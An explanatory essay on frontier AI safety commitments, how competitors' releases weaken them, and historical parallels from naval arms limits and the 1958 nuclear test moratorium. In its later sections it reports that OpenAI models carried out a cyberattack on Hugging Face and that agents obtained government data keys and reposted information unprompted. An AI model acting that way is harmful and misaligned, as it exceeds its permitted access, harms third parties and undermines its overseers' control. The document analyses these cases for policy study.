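# Designing AI safety commitments that stay useful after a rival's sudden capability jump

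## What is a safety commitment, and how can a rival's release undo it?

A safety commitment is a published promise by a company or government about what it will or won't do to limit severe harm from artificial intelligence. OpenAI's safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures people in their thousands, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars.

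Most such promises come from the companies that build frontier models, meaning AI models at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Astra are current examples. A model can lose this status without changing if a competitor releases a better one.

A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a company has said it will apply stronger safeguards. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk from a model, such as a filter that blocks dangerous questions, protection against theft, or monitoring of what users and the model do. An if-then commitment combines a threshold and a safeguard in a promise of the form "if a model can do X, then safeguards Y must be in place before we go on". The requirement to have safeguards in place before going on is the most burdensome part, because it may oblige a company to hold back a finished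 product.

### A promise about biological weapons, step by step

Few people know how to make a biological weapon, and even fewer want to. The worry is that a sufficiently capable model could give a would-be attacker the expert advice they lack. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of if-then commitments in 2023, worked through an example of a commitment to address this danger in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). OpenAI and Anthropic have both adopted very similar commitments.

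The developer begins with a test. Ideally, it would give determined people with no relevant expertise money, time, basic equipment and the model, ask them to produce and release a weapon, and compare their success with that of a control group without the model. Nobody can run that experiment, so developers approximate it. They can set volunteers laboratory tasks with a harmless stand-in, or have a human expert pose as a future model in a chat to find out where advice helps most. More often, they ask the model exam-like questions, because this is quick. OpenAI's questions cover five stages of making a weapon, from the idea to the release. The company tests a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, because a determined attacker may find a way past the refusals.

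Because quick tests are easier than the real task, a model that fails them is probably far from dangerous, but one that passes may or may not be dangerous. Karnofsky therefore suggests a buffer, so that safeguards are required when the tests show a model nearing the threshold, before it has clearly crossed.

In Karnofsky's example, a model crosses the threshold if its advice would give an attacker with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise, a better than one-in-ten chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology is vaguer. A model crosses it by giving a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 could offer. Because the comparison is with 2021, the threshold stays crossed however many rival products can later do the same thing.

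Once a model has crossed the threshold, its developer must reliably prevent users from getting the dangerous advice out of it and make it very unlikely that terrorists obtain its weights, the file of learned numbers that makes up the model. Anyone who holds the weights can undo the training that makes the model refuse. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic meets the first requirement with classifiers (programs that screen for dangerous content), access controls for trusted users who need an exemption, and bounties for people who find "jailbreaks", the patterns of dialogue that get round a model's restrictions.

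After testing, OpenAI staff compile the results into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of company leaders. The group can decide that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for a deeper study. A second report covers the safeguards, and the group may recommend release, request more evidence or call for stronger protection. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the process. If the safeguards are not ready, the company does not release the model; in Karnofsky's version, the developer may not even store it. The company therefore decides for itself whether it has to wait, even though waiting puts it at a disadvantage.

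The procedure still produces decisions. When Anthropic (2026) announced the third version of its policy, it reported that it had switched on its safeguards for this class of risk in May 2025, and that it had applied safeguards as a precaution when it could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the higher "Critical" threshold in cybersecurity and so required stronger safeguards.

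### Where the idea came from

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023, presenting it as a way to manage catastrophic risks, with bioweapons as the leading example (Anthropic, 2023). The company loosely followed the biosafety levels that the US government sets for dangerous pathogens, and promised to pause the scaling of its models, or delay their release, whenever its safety procedures lagged behind. Unlike the highest biosafety levels, which deal with existing pathogens, Anthropic's rules were for systems that nobody had built, and the company compared writing them to "building the airplane while flying it". Karnofsky had worked on the public case for such policies with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar frameworks within months. In May 2024 sixteen companies agreed to the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments,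 AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and more joined later. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists Amazon, Microsoft, Samsung, Mistral AI and Zhipu.ai among the original signatories. Each company promised to set thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below them. Karnofsky's Carnegie paper explained the general form of these policies to outsiders in September 2024. That December, *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposed six capabilities that might serve as thresholds.

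### Rules, promises, goals and laws

People use "commitment" for obligations of very different strength. A binding rule applies whatever happens. Anthropic, for example, has bound itself to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. A conditional promise applies only after some event, as the biological-weapons promise does when a model crosses the threshold.

A public goal is weaker because whoever sets it can miss it without breaking their word. Anthropic's safety roadmap is a dated list of such goals, which the company says are not "hard commitments". One goal, set in February 2026 with a deadline of January 2027, was to build an internal method of finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological weapons filters that would match all of its bounty hunters combined. Anthropic completed it on 6 October, according to *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). If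 the company had failed, it would have owed the public only an explanation.

A law differs from all of these because the company cannot repeal it. Anthropic can amend even its firmest rule if its board approves and it publishes the change. It has issued nine versions of its policy since 2023, and version 3.4 was still current in December 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). California, New York and the European Union have begun to require frontier developers to write and publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. OpenAI addresses the Californian and European duties in a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI (2026) explained that its voluntary Preparedness Framework remains the foundation and includes practices that go further than the law requires.

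Readers can easily mistake a conditional commitment for an unconditional one. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, that many people took Anthropic's old promise to pause as unconditional, although a footnote let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor pressed on without equivalent ones. When Anthropic dropped the promise in February 2026, some of those people lost trust in its other commitments too. A commitment lets other people count on a company's caution beforehand. Companies can also act cautiously of their own accord, as Anthropic did nine months after dropping the promise, when it paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026).

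### Four ways a commitment comes undone

A capability jump is a rival's advance that is larger or earlier than a plan assumed. Its plainest effect is to make safety commitments more expensive. A company that accepts a month's delay for safety loses a month's extra revenue if it is in the lead, but it may permanently lose customers if a rival already sells something better. The running costs of safety measures also become harder to bear. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the compute overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 percent, and a competitor without such monitoring can use that computing power for its customers or its research.

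A rival's release can also make a safeguard prevent less harm, because the dangerous capability is now available elsewhere. Suppose a company's model refuses to help with weapons, and a competitor then publishes the weights of an equally capable model that doesn't refuse. The company's refusals still work as well as before, but an attacker can use the competitor's model instead.

Absolute risk is the total chance of severe harm from a system, whatever other systems exist. Marginal risk is the harm that a system adds to what other available systems already make possible. Suppose that the company's model, unfiltered and with no rival model available, would create a 4 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe each year, and that a perfect filter removes all of it. Once a rival's model has created the same 4 in 1,000 chance, removing the filter might add only 0.5 in 1,000. The filter then prevents an eighth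 of the harm it used to prevent, although the unfiltered model's absolute risk is unchanged. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), Anthropic made an absolute commitment to keep risks "below acceptable levels". OpenAI conceded in its 2025 framework that another developer's release without safeguards could limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards achieve.

Dates, tests and thresholds also become outdated. A roadmap that schedules stronger security for January offers no protection against a capability that a rival releases the previous June. Tests may become outdated even more easily. Once Anthropic's models could pass most of the quick biology tests, those tests could no longer show that the risk was low. The company looked for better evidence, including by supporting a long laboratory trial, but more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Ordinary progress, including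 Anthropic's own, made the quick tests inadequate. A competitor's sudden leap would make tests inadequate in the same way, with less warning.

Other commitments rest on the hope that competitors will follow. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this the "Race to the Top", in which good practice at one company attracts staff and customers and so pushes competitors to match it. The hope had some basis, since Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have adopted frameworks like Anthropic's. But Anthropic had also hoped that governments would join in by the time models reached the higher thresholds, where a single firm cannot provide the safeguards alone. Its example is a standard of security against the most capable state hackers, which the research institute RAND describes as "currently not possible". By February 2026 the company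 had concluded that governments were moving slowly and that its promises for those levels might be impossible to keep alone. It rewrote its policy in anticipation of a situation it feared, in which one developer pauses while less careful ones carry on, but said this had not yet arisen.

A single release can do several of these things at once, so a company can easily pass off a rise in its own costs as a loss of protection for the public.

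### Useless, or only inconvenient?

Any useful safety commitment will be inconvenient at some point, because a promise that is never inconvenient doesn't change the company's decisions. If a rival's release makes a commitment harder to keep, that alone is not a reason to drop it. The commitment has become useless only if keeping it no longer serves its original purpose, so the test is whether it still changes decisions in the right direction after the release.

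The test compares what the company would do after the rival's release with the promise in force and without it. If the company would do the same thing either way, the promise has no effect, however strict it sounds. If its actions would differ, the remaining question is whether the difference lowers the chance of severe harm.

After a rival publishes an equally capable model without safeguards, the biological-weapons promise is inconvenient but can still be useful. Without it, the company might well loosen its filters to save money. Keeping the filters still helps, though less than before, as long as the rival's model is harder to find or run, or some attackers simply use whatever is at hand. The duty to guard the weights keeps more of its value because, as Karnofsky pointed out in the Carnegie Endowment paper, strong security protects against many different threats, plausibly including some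 that nobody has thought of yet.

A promise can also push decisions the wrong way. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Williams and Freund agree that the problem is real, but they point out that a pause would also have been a credible signal that the company thought the danger was serious, and could have prompted others to act. Which effect is larger presumably depends on how close behind the rivals are and whether anyone in government is paying attention.

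Anthropic reportedly also found a less obvious fault in its old policy. Finding that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have triggered very costly safeguards, or even a pause, which gave the company a reason not to make that finding. A rival's jump strengthens this incentive because an honest finding would then hurt the company more. Such a rule can fail the test even if nobody breaks it, because the decision it changes may be what the company reports about its own models.

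## What have AI companies done when rivals pulled ahead?

When a rival has pulled ahead, companies have usually changed their launch dates before they changed any published promise.

### Launches after ChatGPT, R1 and Gemini 3

Google reacted to ChatGPT before if-then commitments existed. The company had owned a capable chatbot model, LaMDA, since 2021, but let the public try it only in small demonstrations. CNBC reported that in mid-December 2022, two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google's managers were still telling staff that the company had to move more conservatively than a start-up. By 21 December the New York Times had reported a "code red" at Google. In January 2023 the newspaper described a plan to unveil more than 20 AI products that year, with a "green lane" to speed up reviews of whether products were fair and ethical. Google announced its chatbot, Bard, 68 days after ChatGPT's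 release and opened it to the public six weeks later.

Google responded by shortening a safety step, or at least planning to. Bloomberg reported in April 2023 that the head of Google's AI governance group had overruled members of her team who judged Bard unready. She said that senior leaders had made the decision and that it covered only a limited experiment. The reviewers were worried about false and harmful advice, not mass casualties, and Google had published no threshold that would have required it to wait.

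The evidence is weaker for OpenAI's reaction to DeepSeek, a Chinese company that published the weights of its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025. A week later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the company would "pull up some releases". OpenAI released its next model, o3-mini, on 31 January, but it had said in December that the launch would be around the end of January, so R1 can't have moved the date by much. Deep research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports, followed on 2 February. OpenAI had announced no date for it, and outsiders can't tell whether the release was brought forward. OpenAI didn't publish the safety report for deep research until 25 February, more than three weeks after the first paying customers got access. The public learned about the tests late, but this doesn't show that OpenAI cut the tests themselves.

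Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025, and on 1 December OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" in a memo to staff, according to the Wall Street Journal and The Information. OpenAI postponed work on advertising, health and shopping agents, and a personal assistant called Pulse, and moved people to improving ChatGPT. It released GPT-5.2 ten days after the memo. The Wall Street Journal reported that some employees had wanted more time to improve the model. Fidji Simo, an OpenAI executive, said the code red had helped with the release but was not the reason for its timing. OpenAI published its safety results on launch day, and the reports about the memo describe postponed products but no skipped safety tests.

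The most specific reports of shortened testing don't link it to a particular rival's release. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed GPT-4o's safety testing into about a week to meet a May launch date. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that staff and outside testers now had days to examine OpenAI's newest models, down from months. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient. That claim is plausible for exam-like questions, but much less plausible for the slow trials with human volunteers that come closest to measuring the real danger.

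Days later OpenAI published the version of its Preparedness Framework that lets it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) reported this alongside accusations that the company was lowering its standards to release faster and publishing its test results late. The week before, twelve former employees had argued in a court brief that the company's planned restructuring would encourage it to cut even more corners. The new clause appeared twelve weeks after R1 and may have been a response to it, but the clause covers any future rival, so it could as easily have come from general competitive pressure.

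### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

The largest retreat from a published commitment came from Anthropic in February 2026, and no rival's release set it off.

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy, dated 19 September 2023, already let the company loosen its own restrictions, but only in an extreme emergency, for instance if a reckless actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. Version 2.0, dated 15 October 2024, widened this into the exception for less careful competitors, which Williams and Freund trace through the versions. The exception applied even if a rival was only about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds, and Anthropic would then have to press the US government to regulate. Two smaller revisions followed in March and May 2025.

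Under those versions, Anthropic started from strict safeguards and could relax them if rivals were careless. Since version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, it has started from the safeguards it expects to manage alone, and it will add stronger ones only if other companies do the same or if it has a clear lead. It kept the safeguards already in force, including the filters against biological weapons, and mostly gave up commitments to measures it had not yet built. It turned its commitment to protect model weights against state-backed thieves into a recommendation for the whole industry. It also removed a threshold for models that could do the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. It had promised to explain, when a model reached that threshold, how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The remaining threshold for automated research is higher and covers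 a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

Anthropic presented the change as the answer to a collective action problem, in which one party's good conduct achieves little unless others join in. It argued that a pause by one company alone could make the world less safe. This argument holds only if rivals are less careful and keep going during the pause, and if the safety research and influence the paused company loses are worth more than the warning its pause would give. Anthropic did not show that all these conditions held in February 2026, and it admitted that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that it would help nobody for Anthropic to stop training models, and that promises binding only one company made little sense while competitors raced ahead.

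There can be good reasons to change a promise before a crisis comes. Williams and Freund considered what else Anthropic could have done. It could have kept its promise and paused, but then it would have fallen behind. It could have kept the promise and used its exception when the time came, but then it would have had a motive to argue that its model added little risk, even if that was untrue. They preferred Anthropic's decision to drop the promise openly and offer more public reporting in exchange. Their first reaction had been "rather negative", and they still thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, though they had doubted that it would ever pause. They also thought Anthropic could have made more promises that didn't depend on anyone else, such as keeping a minimum number of staff on its safety goals or requiring board approval to release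 models above a certain capability. Both would be small burdens, and Anthropic could keep them whatever a rival released.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was harsher. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he thanked the company for admitting the change in advance, but argued that it had broken promises people had relied on and made future agreements between companies and governments harder. One objection is that Anthropic may now cross a threshold before anyone else, when its model could add a great deal to the danger. Under the old exception, a rival had to be at or near the threshold before Anthropic could relax, so Anthropic's own model would have added only a little. The collective action argument supports keeping up with a careless rival much better than it supports getting there first. Anthropic could reply that a careful company needs the lead to have any influence, but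 that depends on how much safer it is than the company in second place, which the policy doesn't establish.

The two sides also disagree about what Anthropic had promised. The company had always reserved the right to amend the policy. But Mowshowitz quotes Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, telling a critic some years earlier that the conditions for a pause were very clear. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, recalled that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Hubinger responds that he had described where the lines were, but had never said they would not move. Sam Bowman, another Anthropic researcher, conceded that the company had misjudged how governments and other developers would behave, but maintained that the new commitments still had some force. Habryka agreed that the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic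 was right to abandon it, but he thought the company was wrong to have published it.

Mowshowitz predicted that Anthropic would now use its competitors as an excuse to go ahead with almost anything, and promised to admit he was wrong if the company ever paused for an extended period at real cost to itself. In November 2026, Anthropic announced a halt in general releases of new advanced models. This is the first real test of his prediction, but the halt is too recent to count as an extended pause.

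### Was competition the reason?

Commentators have offered at least four explanations for the February revision: competition, thresholds nobody could measure, security standards one company could not meet alone, and governments that failed to act. Anthropic itself cited all four.

Anthropic gave competition as its most prominent reason, but it named no company that was about to overtake it, and Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was arguably in the lead. If competition was the cause, Anthropic was responding to an ongoing fear of being overtaken rather than to a specific advance by a rival.

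Anthropic did have difficulty measuring how dangerous its models were. Mowshowitz, citing Anthropic's review of its policy, noted that the thresholds had not produced agreement about how dangerous any given model was, especially in biology. Anthropic wrote in the new version that it could not yet specify which tests would show that a model had crossed a threshold. This difficulty is a good explanation for the decision to stop prescribing detailed safeguards two levels ahead, but a weaker one for dropping the pause, because a company that can't tell whether its model is dangerous could just as well wait until it can.

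The security standards explain more of Anthropic's decision to abandon its pause commitment. If nobody knows how to protect model weights from the best state hackers, a promise to pause until they are safe means pausing for years. Karnofsky, who led the revision, stressed how much effort even the existing level of protection had taken. But an impossible standard is a reason to abandon a pause only if a long pause is unacceptable, and for Anthropic it was unacceptable mainly because rivals would carry on. The lack of regulation matters for the same reason, since a law that held back every developer would have removed the competitive argument. Williams and Freund conclude that Anthropic, by its own logic, should have been campaigning harder for stronger rules.

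These explanations are therefore compatible. The impossible standards meant a pause would be long, and the rivals and lack of laws meant a long pause would be damaging to Anthropic. Consistent with this reading, Anthropic kept the protections it had already put in place and dropped those whose burden was unknown or enormous. If doubts about measurement had driven the whole revision, the biological-weapons safeguards would have been an obvious candidate for loosening, because the evidence was most disputed in biology.

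### How many companies have weakened their pledges?

In July 2026, NPR and other news outlets reported that leading AI companies had weakened their safety commitments. Their reports were based on the *AI Safety Index* (2026), the fourth edition of a report card from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The index covers nine companies in the United States, China and Europe. The institute's staff collected public documents, news reports and test results up to 3 June 2026, and five of the nine companies returned its 35-question survey. Seven outside experts graded the companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Each expert graded only the areas they knew and chose how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged the grades. Anthropic scored highest, with 2.66 on a scale that runs to 4.3, and Mistral scored lowest, with 0.33.

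The institute found that four of the nine companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) had weakened or voided pledges to pause if their models approached a danger line. Only five of the nine had published a safety framework, so four of the five that could have weakened their commitments did so. The exception was xAI, but the reviewers gave it little credit because they found nothing in its framework that connected a crossed threshold to a decision about release.

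The count is less systematic than the rest of the study. The main text attributes the findings about each company's retreat to individual reviewers rather than to a fixed rule for what counts as weakening, and the four cases differ. Anthropic replaced a promise with a conditional intention, OpenAI added room to adjust its requirements to competitors' behaviour, and one reviewer judged that Google DeepMind had "effectively voided" an earlier pledge. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) pointed out that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic risk and that several panel members share its concerns. Mistral complained to Axios that the method penalises companies that publish their models' weights. These objections apply more to the grades than to the count, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of the public frameworks.

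The study can't connect the retreats to rivals' releases, because the institute did not date each change or compare it with a timeline of launches. Some of the companies did make their new terms depend on what competitors do, which shows that they had competition in mind when they wrote them. One reviewer described how safety rules could weaken even without a launch, since companies that each excuse themselves from strict rules whenever the others are lax can all loosen their rules together.

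### Pauses that no rival caused

The study's evidence ended in June, and the clearest cases of restraint came afterwards. In July 2026, OpenAI models carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models on research jobs that could execute code or reach the internet, and checked each type of job before allowing it to resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed that the company had paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models meant for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The company reported "great cost and delays to frontier research".

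A published commitment also affected OpenAI's development of its Astra model that month. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, at which a model can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's framework of April 2025, written before Astra existed, requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model, even if the company decides not to release it. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company slowed Astra's development until those safeguards were ready and paused internal work that fell short of the new security requirements. OpenAI therefore applied the framework without confirmation that Astra had reached the Critical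 level.

OpenAI paused again in September. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company made the decision hours after disclosing, on 25 September, that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites over the summer. The agents had found keys for access to government data at the Department of Education and, in a case involving the Securities and Exchange Commission, had reposted public information elsewhere without being told to. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, gives different dates. It says the company halted training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. If those dates are right, the pause began five days before the disclosure, so embarrassment over the disclosure can't have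 caused it.

Public pressure may still have influenced OpenAI's decision to pause. Condon describes lawmakers and technical experts urging the companies to slow down, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic also calling for a slowdown. But President Trump said that the country would not be "putting on brakes", so OpenAI did not pause simply to preempt a federal order. It also had no assurance that its competitors would pause too. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that, in a later proposal for common safety checks, the company said its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and argued that a developer who holds back alone can fall behind.

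Anthropic has also held back at some cost. It restricted access to Mythos, a model that had found thousands of unknown software flaws, then released a successor with safeguards to the public in June 2026. The Future of Life Institute also records that Anthropic gave up a Pentagon contract because it would not allow unrestricted use of its model, citing autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Mowshowitz takes more hope from a company taking a stand like this in the moment than from its promises about what it will do later.

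### What a dozen cases can say about cause

The public record is short, and most of it concerns two companies. It consists of three launches or reorganisations that followed a rival's release within days or months, a handful of weakened pledges not tied to any particular release, and a few pauses that followed a company's own incidents or test results. It is also incomplete, because journalists hear about a "code red" when someone leaks the memo, but outsiders don't find out when a company quietly shortens a test or decides to change nothing in response to a rival's release.

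Timing is the best evidence available of whether rivals caused these companies' actions. The evidence is good for Google in 2022, when managers defended caution one week and the company was in emergency mode the next. It is poor for o3-mini, which OpenAI released when it had said it would. Timing is little help in explaining the weakened pledges, because competition, slow governments and improving models were all present before, during and after each revision. Nobody can observe what Anthropic would have written in February 2026 without rivals.

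The pauses show that a single company can restrain itself despite competition. OpenAI stopped important work twice in one summer and autumn while racing against Anthropic and Google. But one pause in training lasted about two weeks and the other eleven days, and a company can make up delays that short. The pauses are weak evidence about whether any company would accept a halt of months or years, which the promise Anthropic dropped could have required.

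Astra comes closest to a test of whether a commitment changes behaviour under competition. OpenAI slowed development as well as release, as its rule required, but the shock of the Hugging Face attack might have led it to do the same without a rule. The rivalry was also less severe than it might have been. Anthropic had reached alarming cyber capabilities months earlier but had restricted Mythos, so OpenAI could hardly have cited a careless competitor as a reason to relax. No company is publicly known to have faced the harder situation in which its own model has crossed a threshold, its safeguards are not ready, and a rival is already selling an equally capable model without comparable safeguards.

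## What happened to earlier plans when a rival moved suddenly?

Navies, weapons laboratories, a scientific project and an aircraft maker have all been partway through a costly plan when a rival moved. Their records are fuller than those of the AI companies, and enough time has passed to see which parts of each plan failed.

### Battleships and the 14-inch gun

In 1930 Britain, the United States and Japan agreed in London to limit the total tonnage of their cruisers, destroyers and submarines. France and Italy did not accept these limits, so the three countries included Article 21, soon known as the escalator clause, to allow for shipbuilding by countries outside the limits. If one of the three governments thought such a country's new ships materially affected its security, it could exceed its own limits after telling the other two how much extra tonnage it needed, in which class of ship,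 and why. The other two could then add a proportionate amount. The text of the clause is in a parliamentary print held by the National Library of New Zealand.

Britain started this process in the summer of 1936, when it announced that it would keep 40,000 tons of old destroyers above its limit. The New Zealand Herald's *Competitive Naval Policies* (1936) reported that the United States "very reluctantly" did the same and that Japan kept extra destroyers and submarines. Britain had hoped to arrange the matter by friendly negotiation, but the U.S. State Department preferred that it invoke Article 21, and reserved the right to keep a proportionate American excess. Nobody broke the treaty, and each government knew how far the others had moved, but all three navies kept more ships than they had planned. Robert Bingham, the American ambassador in London, reported that the British saw nothing very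 alarming in Japan's 15,598 tons of old submarines.

The treaty that replaced this one dropped the limits on total tonnage and restricted the size of individual ships and guns instead. Japan walked out of the conference in January 1936, and the United States, Britain and France signed in March. Article 4, reproduced in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, barred battleships from displacing more than 35,000 tons or carrying a gun with a bore wider than 14 inches. The gun limit would rise to 16 inches if Japan or any of the other four powers that had signed the Washington naval treaty of 1922 failed to accept 14 inches by 1 April 1937.

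Article 25 provided a slower way out. If a country outside the treaty built or authorised an oversized ship, a member could depart from the limits as far as it thought its security required. The member first had to state exactly how far it would depart and why, consult the others about keeping the departure small, and wait three months. After that, every member was free to depart, but each still had to send the others the particulars of a new ship before laying its keel.

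In January 1936, Norman Davis, who led the American delegation, described to Washington a dispute among the negotiators over which gun limit should be the default. The Americans wanted a 16-inch limit that would fall to 14 if everyone agreed, while the British wanted a 14-inch limit that would rise to 16 if anyone refused. The British got their version. Admiral Chatfield, the head of the Royal Navy, said the result would be the same either way, but the British wording would put more moral pressure on Japan.

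The result was the same only for a navy that could wait to learn which limit applied. Heavy guns and their turrets take years to design and make. In the same talks, Chatfield told the Americans that Britain's first two new battleships would have 14-inch guns whatever happened, because changing the design would delay them. The Admiralty ordered the turrets in May 1936, according to a naval staff memorandum that Winston Churchill summarised in his memoir *The Gathering Storm* (Distributed Proofreaders Canada, 2019).

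Japan's refusal surprised almost nobody, but it came late. When Britain pressed for an answer on 18 January 1937, Japan objected to limiting the size of guns without also limiting the number of ships, and promised a definite reply in a week or a little more. Cordell Hull (1937), the American secretary of state, passed this on to his representative in Switzerland. The reply took almost ten weeks. Anthony Eden, the British foreign secretary, told the House of Commons that Japan had declined on 27 March, five days before the deadline (Hansard, 1937).

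By then Britain had also lost the chance to choose larger guns for three more ships. The historian Matthew Wright explains on the naval history site Navy General Board that the Admiralty had hoped to put 16-inch guns on the battleships of its 1937 programme. It would have had to order them by late 1936, when Japan had not yet answered and the navy lacked skilled draughtsmen to draw new designs. It ordered three more 14-inch ships because the drawings were ready. With the two earlier ships, they made up the King George V class.

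American designers prepared for either answer. They planned to give the two North Carolina-class ships twelve 14-inch guns in four-gun turrets, but Admiral Standley, the chief of naval operations, required a design that could take three-gun turrets with 16-inch guns instead. The Americans accepted compromises elsewhere in the ship to make the turrets interchangeable. The British could have done something similar but did not.

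Two months after the deadline, the United States had still not chosen the larger guns. On 4 June 1937, the State Department instructed its ambassadors to ask the other four powers whether they would keep to 14-inch guns anyway, and to request an answer before 21 June. Japan refused again unless the Americans and British accepted equal numbers of battleships. President Roosevelt, who had not wanted his country to be the first to adopt the bigger gun, ordered 16-inch guns on 10 July. The New York Navy Yard laid the keel of the *North Carolina* on 27 October, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *North Carolina III (BB-55)*.

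The rule that a trigger must fire before the irreversible order fits only Britain's three later ships well. The treaty's deadline fell several months after the last date for ordering their guns. Diplomats had chosen the deadline to suit the negotiations, and Japan could use all the time it allowed. The rule fits Britain's first two ships less well, because the Admiralty had already decided that it would rather have them early than with bigger guns. It doesn't fit the American ships at all, because their designers committed to a hull before the trigger fired but had paid to keep the guns changeable.

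Britain lost a moderate amount of firepower. According to figures Churchill obtained, nine 14-inch guns fired 6.38 tons of shell at once and nine 16-inch guns fired 9.55 tons. The King George V class ended up with ten 14-inch guns, so each ship fired about 7.1 tons, a quarter less than a ship with nine 16-inch guns. The Admiralty had given up two more guns for thicker armour, which it designed to resist 16-inch shells. The Americans' flexibility also had a drawback, because their ships got the larger guns but had armour designed against 14-inch shells.

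It is also unclear whether Britain should have waited. The Admiralty told Churchill that a delay until April 1937 would have left it with two new battleships by 1941 instead of five. That estimate came from officials defending their own decision, and it was too optimistic, since only three of the five had entered service by the end of 1941. Churchill blamed a late change to one turret for delaying the first two by at least a year. But Britain began its first 16-inch ships of the new generation only in 1939 and never finished them, while the 14-inch ships helped to sink the *Bismarck* in 1941 and the *Scharnhorst* in 1943. Churchill had always disliked the smaller gun, but he accepted it for the first five ships after reading the Admiralty's paper. He urged the navy to complete the designs for larger guns as a precaution and to make the tools for them, "even at considerable expense".

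The limit of 35,000 tons outlasted the limit on guns by fifteen months. In February 1938 Britain, France and the United States asked Japan whether it was building anything larger, and Japan would not tell them. On 31 March the three governments opened talks under Article 25. Britain wanted a new limit nearer 40,000 tons, partly because its home dockyards could not take much wider ships. Hull replied that the United States would accept 45,000 tons or no limit, and in June the three governments settled on 45,000. Wright notes in a companion piece for Navy General Board that the British and Americans believed Japan's new ships would displace at least 43,000 tons. The *Yamato* and its sister ship displaced well over 60,000.

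### The nuclear test moratorium

On 31 October 1958 the United States stopped testing nuclear weapons for a year, on the understanding that the Soviet Union would stop too, while the two countries and Britain negotiated a permanent ban. Each government announced its own pause without a treaty, and they never agreed on how much notice to give before resuming tests or on what would count as a breach.

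Gaps in the testing moratorium appeared quickly. The Soviet Union went on testing until 3 November, but President Eisenhower did not resume American tests in response. Scientists at Los Alamos later ran experiments that each released less nuclear energy than a pound of explosive, and the American government chose not to count them as tests. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower announced that the American promise had expired, but said the United States would give public notice before testing again. A few days later the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, pledged not to test unless Western nations did. France, which had promised nothing, exploded its first bomb in February 1960, and nobody had settled whether a French test released the Soviet Union from Khrushchev's pledge.

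Even so, neither superpower exploded a nuclear weapon for almost three years. On 31 August 1961, the Soviet government announced that it would resume testing, giving France's tests as one of its reasons. It began the next day and exploded 45 devices in 65 days, including the largest bomb in history, at about 50 megatons. A series that large takes a long time to prepare, so the Soviet government had probably been planning to resume testing while the talks were still going on.

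The United States therefore had one day's notice and was badly prepared. After 1958 it had dismantled most of what it needed for tests in Nevada and the Pacific. President Kennedy (1961) gave the order on 5 September in *Statement by the President on Ordering Resumption of Underground Nuclear Tests*, and the first explosion followed ten days later. The larger atmospheric tests, which needed ships, aircraft and instruments around remote islands, did not start until late April 1962, almost eight months after the Soviet series began. The people who had to restart the programme found even the underground tests painful to resume.

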